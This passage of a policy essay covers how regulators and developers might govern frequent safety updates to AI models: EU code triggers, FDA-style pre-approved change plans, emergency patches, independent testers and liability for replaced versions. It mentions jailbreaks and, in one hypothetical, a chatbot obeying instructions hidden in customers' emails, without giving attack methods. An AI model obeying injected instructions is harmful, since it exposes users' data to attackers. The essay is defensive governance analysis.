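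Under the code, a provider must update its safety report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case that the risks are acceptable "has been materially undermined". The code's examples include further training, new tools, serious incidents, near misses and discoveries that cast doubt on earlier tests. If the trigger is a deliberate change to a model on the market, the provider must complete a full risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. It can reuse any parts of the old assessment that still apply.

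This is a better trigger than a limit on computing power because it depends on whether the earlier evidence still supports the claim. But the provider makes that judgment itself, and if nobody has looked for a regression, it has no grounds to believe that one has occurred. The code partly makes up for this by requiring lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points that the provider chooses and justifies.

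The code also requires a new report on the provider's most capable models at least every six months. One exemption applies if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (what it can do, what it tends to do and what it has access to) haven't changed. OpenAI's framework is looser and requires no update if "capabilities have not materially changed". Hardening mostly changes what a model tends to do, so six months of retraining against jailbreaks would rule out the exemption under the code's wording but not under OpenAI's. OpenAI's document is only a public summary of its framework for the EU, so the full version may be stricter.

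Another exemption covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, a model must not score materially higher than the earlier one on quick benchmarks of dangerous abilities, and it must have no known difference that would raise the risk. Those benchmarks wouldn't detect a weaker safeguard, and a regression counts as a known difference only after someone finds it.

The code covers changes to hidden instructions better than the state laws do. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) points out that the safety report has to include these instructions. Changing one can therefore make the report inaccurate even if the weights stay the same.

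### Plans approved in advance

Medical regulators faced a similar problem earlier, because makers of diagnostic software want to keep retraining it on new data. In the United States, a maker normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022 the law has let the FDA approve some of these changes in advance, as part of a predetermined change control plan. The agency's guidance of December 2024 describes three parts:

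- a list of the specific changes the maker intends to make
- a protocol for making each change, including the data, the retraining, the tests and the results required to pass
- an assessment of each change's benefits and risks, and of how the maker will control the risks

Suppose a company sells software that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Its plan might allow retraining on pictures from new cameras, provided the software still detects at least 90% of cancers in a fixed set of test cases. If a retrained version passes, the company could release it without asking the FDA again. It couldn't release a version that fails, or use the plan to start diagnosing a different disease.

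The AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider has to check the system against the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first check and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications. It is less clear whether a model that a company retrains in its own data centres and ships as an update "continues to learn" in this sense. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

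Much of the FDA's approach could apply to hardening. A developer could get approval for a plan that lets it retrain its filters on newly reported attacks but not give the model new tools. The plan could set limits for successful attacks, regressions and wrongly blocked requests, all measured from a fixed baseline. Chishti and colleagues propose similar gates for businesses that use other companies' models. They leave open how strict the limits should be, because tight ones cause false alarms and loose ones let serious failures through.

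The test cases are harder to carry over. A fixed set of photographs can remain a fair test of skin cancer software for years because the cancers don't adapt to the software. Attackers change their methods, and nobody can list future attacks in a plan, so the plan would have to specify how the developer obtains new ones. For example, it could require an independent team to spend 100 hours attacking each major version, and require every confirmed attack to be added to the quick test within two days.

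The plan should also provide for approval to lapse if someone finds a kind of attack that its tests don't cover, or if retraining can't bring successful attacks back below the limit. The developer would then have to make a new case for approval. Even with these conditions, approval would mean only that the developer has a sound way of responding to attacks, which is less than the FDA can infer from a device that passes its tests.

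Somebody also has to approve the change plan. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks but doesn't assign any agency to approve them. A developer that approves its own change plan could set limits it knows it will meet.

### Urgent fixes

Requiring full tests before every update would leave users exposed while the tests run. Exempting safety fixes would avoid the delay, but fixes can make old attacks work again, and developers could label almost any update a safety fix. An update that blocks a new jailbreak might also make the model more persistent at long tasks.

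Suppose an attack succeeds 50 times a day. The developer has a patch that would stop 90% of these attacks but has a 10% chance of reviving an old weakness, which attackers would then exploit 200 times a day. Full tests take ten days, and the quick test described above takes an hour.

| Policy | Expected successful attacks over ten days |
|---|---|
| Wait for the full tests | 500 |
| Release the patch at once | 250 |
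| Release it after the quick test, and wait if the test raises an alarm | About 170 |

Releasing the patch untested is better than waiting here, though waiting would be better if the chance of reviving the old weakness were above 22.5%. Most developers can't estimate that chance well, so they have good reason to run the quick test even in an emergency. The full tests are still necessary afterwards, since the quick test would miss 15% of revived weaknesses in this example and a larger share of new ones.

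The best compromise is probably to release an emergency update first and then test it fully by a set deadline. The FDA lets device makers ship most routine security patches without asking first, though the makers still have to check that the patches work. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity, but it doesn't set a deadline for testing those fixes.

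The EU code lets a provider acting in good faith deliver its full safety report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report without delay. The extension applies only to the report, and the provider must still assess the risks before making a deliberate change that requires a new one. A patch that only strengthens a safeguard may not require a new report, because it doesn't undermine the case that the risks are acceptable. The attack that prompted the patch might undermine that case, but then the provider only has to finish updating the report within "a reasonable amount of time".

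An emergency rule would need limits to keep it from becoming the normal way to ship updates. The patch should contain only the fix. The developer should mark the affected safety claims as suspended and keep the previous version ready. The testing deadline should run from the first untested change. Otherwise, a developer with a 14-day deadline could ship an emergency patch every ten days, resetting the deadline each time, and never have to finish a test.

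Some emergency measures need much less evidence than retraining. If the bookshop's chatbot starts obeying instructions hidden in customers' emails, the developer can cut off its access to email until a fix is ready. This makes the chatbot less useful, but unlike emergency retraining, it can hardly make email attacks more likely to succeed.

### Testers before and after release

Testing before release matters most when a new model has new abilities, because access is hard to take back once millions of people are using it. But outsiders who test only before release examine one version, which may be replaced the next day if the product is updated daily.

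President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for early government testing. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the framework would give the government access to the most powerful models up to 30 days before release. A developer that updates its filters daily could produce 30 versions in that time.

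Anthropic makes different commitments for models and safeguards. It promises the government expanded early access only to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. An update that hardens a model against attacks wouldn't normally qualify. But Anthropic also promises to share the safeguards it builds after significant jailbreaks, which gives testers a reason to test again after release.

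The EU code requires independent outside evaluators for a full assessment, but exempts a model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. A long series of small updates could therefore go without outside testing if the provider considers each one similarly safe. This gap would close if a few trusted testers had permanent accounts, notice of every update and the right to choose which versions to examine. They wouldn't need to test every version, because a developer that doesn't know which ones they will choose has to make sure any of them would pass.

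Independent researchers can find weaknesses that neither the developer nor its chosen testers thought to look for, so their reports should be able to trigger new tests. The state laws do little to ensure this. Members of the public can report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, but under SB 53 these are mostly cases where someone has already been harmed. A jailbreak that a researcher finds before it causes harm usually wouldn't count. Under the EU code, it might count as a near miss, a situation that could have led to a serious incident but didn't, and the provider might then have to update its safety report.

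### Who answers for a version that no longer exists

Suppose an attacker steals a customer's data through the imaginary email assistant on 2 June, and the developer replaces the build the next day. By the time the customer sues, nobody can test the version that failed. The developer can show that the current build resists the attack, but that is irrelevant to whether the old one was safe enough.

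The new state laws don't settle who pays for harm. New York's act gives victims no right to sue for violations of the act, and it lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. It leaves existing legal remedies in place, so victims have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law.

The EU has updated that law for software in its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A software maker can be liable for a defect that an update introduced, or for failing to supply an update that safety required. If the maker doesn't hand over relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. That presumption could help the customer in the example, though a developer might argue that it can't hand over a build it deleted months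 earlier.

Courts shouldn't treat the patch as an admission of fault, because that would give developers a reason to delay fixes. US federal courts generally don't accept a later fix as proof that a product was defective. Under the EU directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better version came out later.

The developer should be responsible for whichever version was live when the harm occurred, and should lose the benefit of the doubt if it destroyed the evidence. The developer chose when to replace that version and what to keep, and the customer had no say in either. A business that stays on an old version after the provider has clearly warned it about a serious attack should share the responsibility if a safer version was available.

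The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires providers to keep descriptions of their models, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. Their reports on serious incidents must identify the model involved and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. These records would help a court work out what the developer knew, but the code doesn't require a working copy of each version. Without one, an expert can check whether the developer tested the old build properly but can't repeat the attack. Developers should therefore keep any build involved in a reported incident until the deadline for legal claims has passed, even if they delete most of the others.
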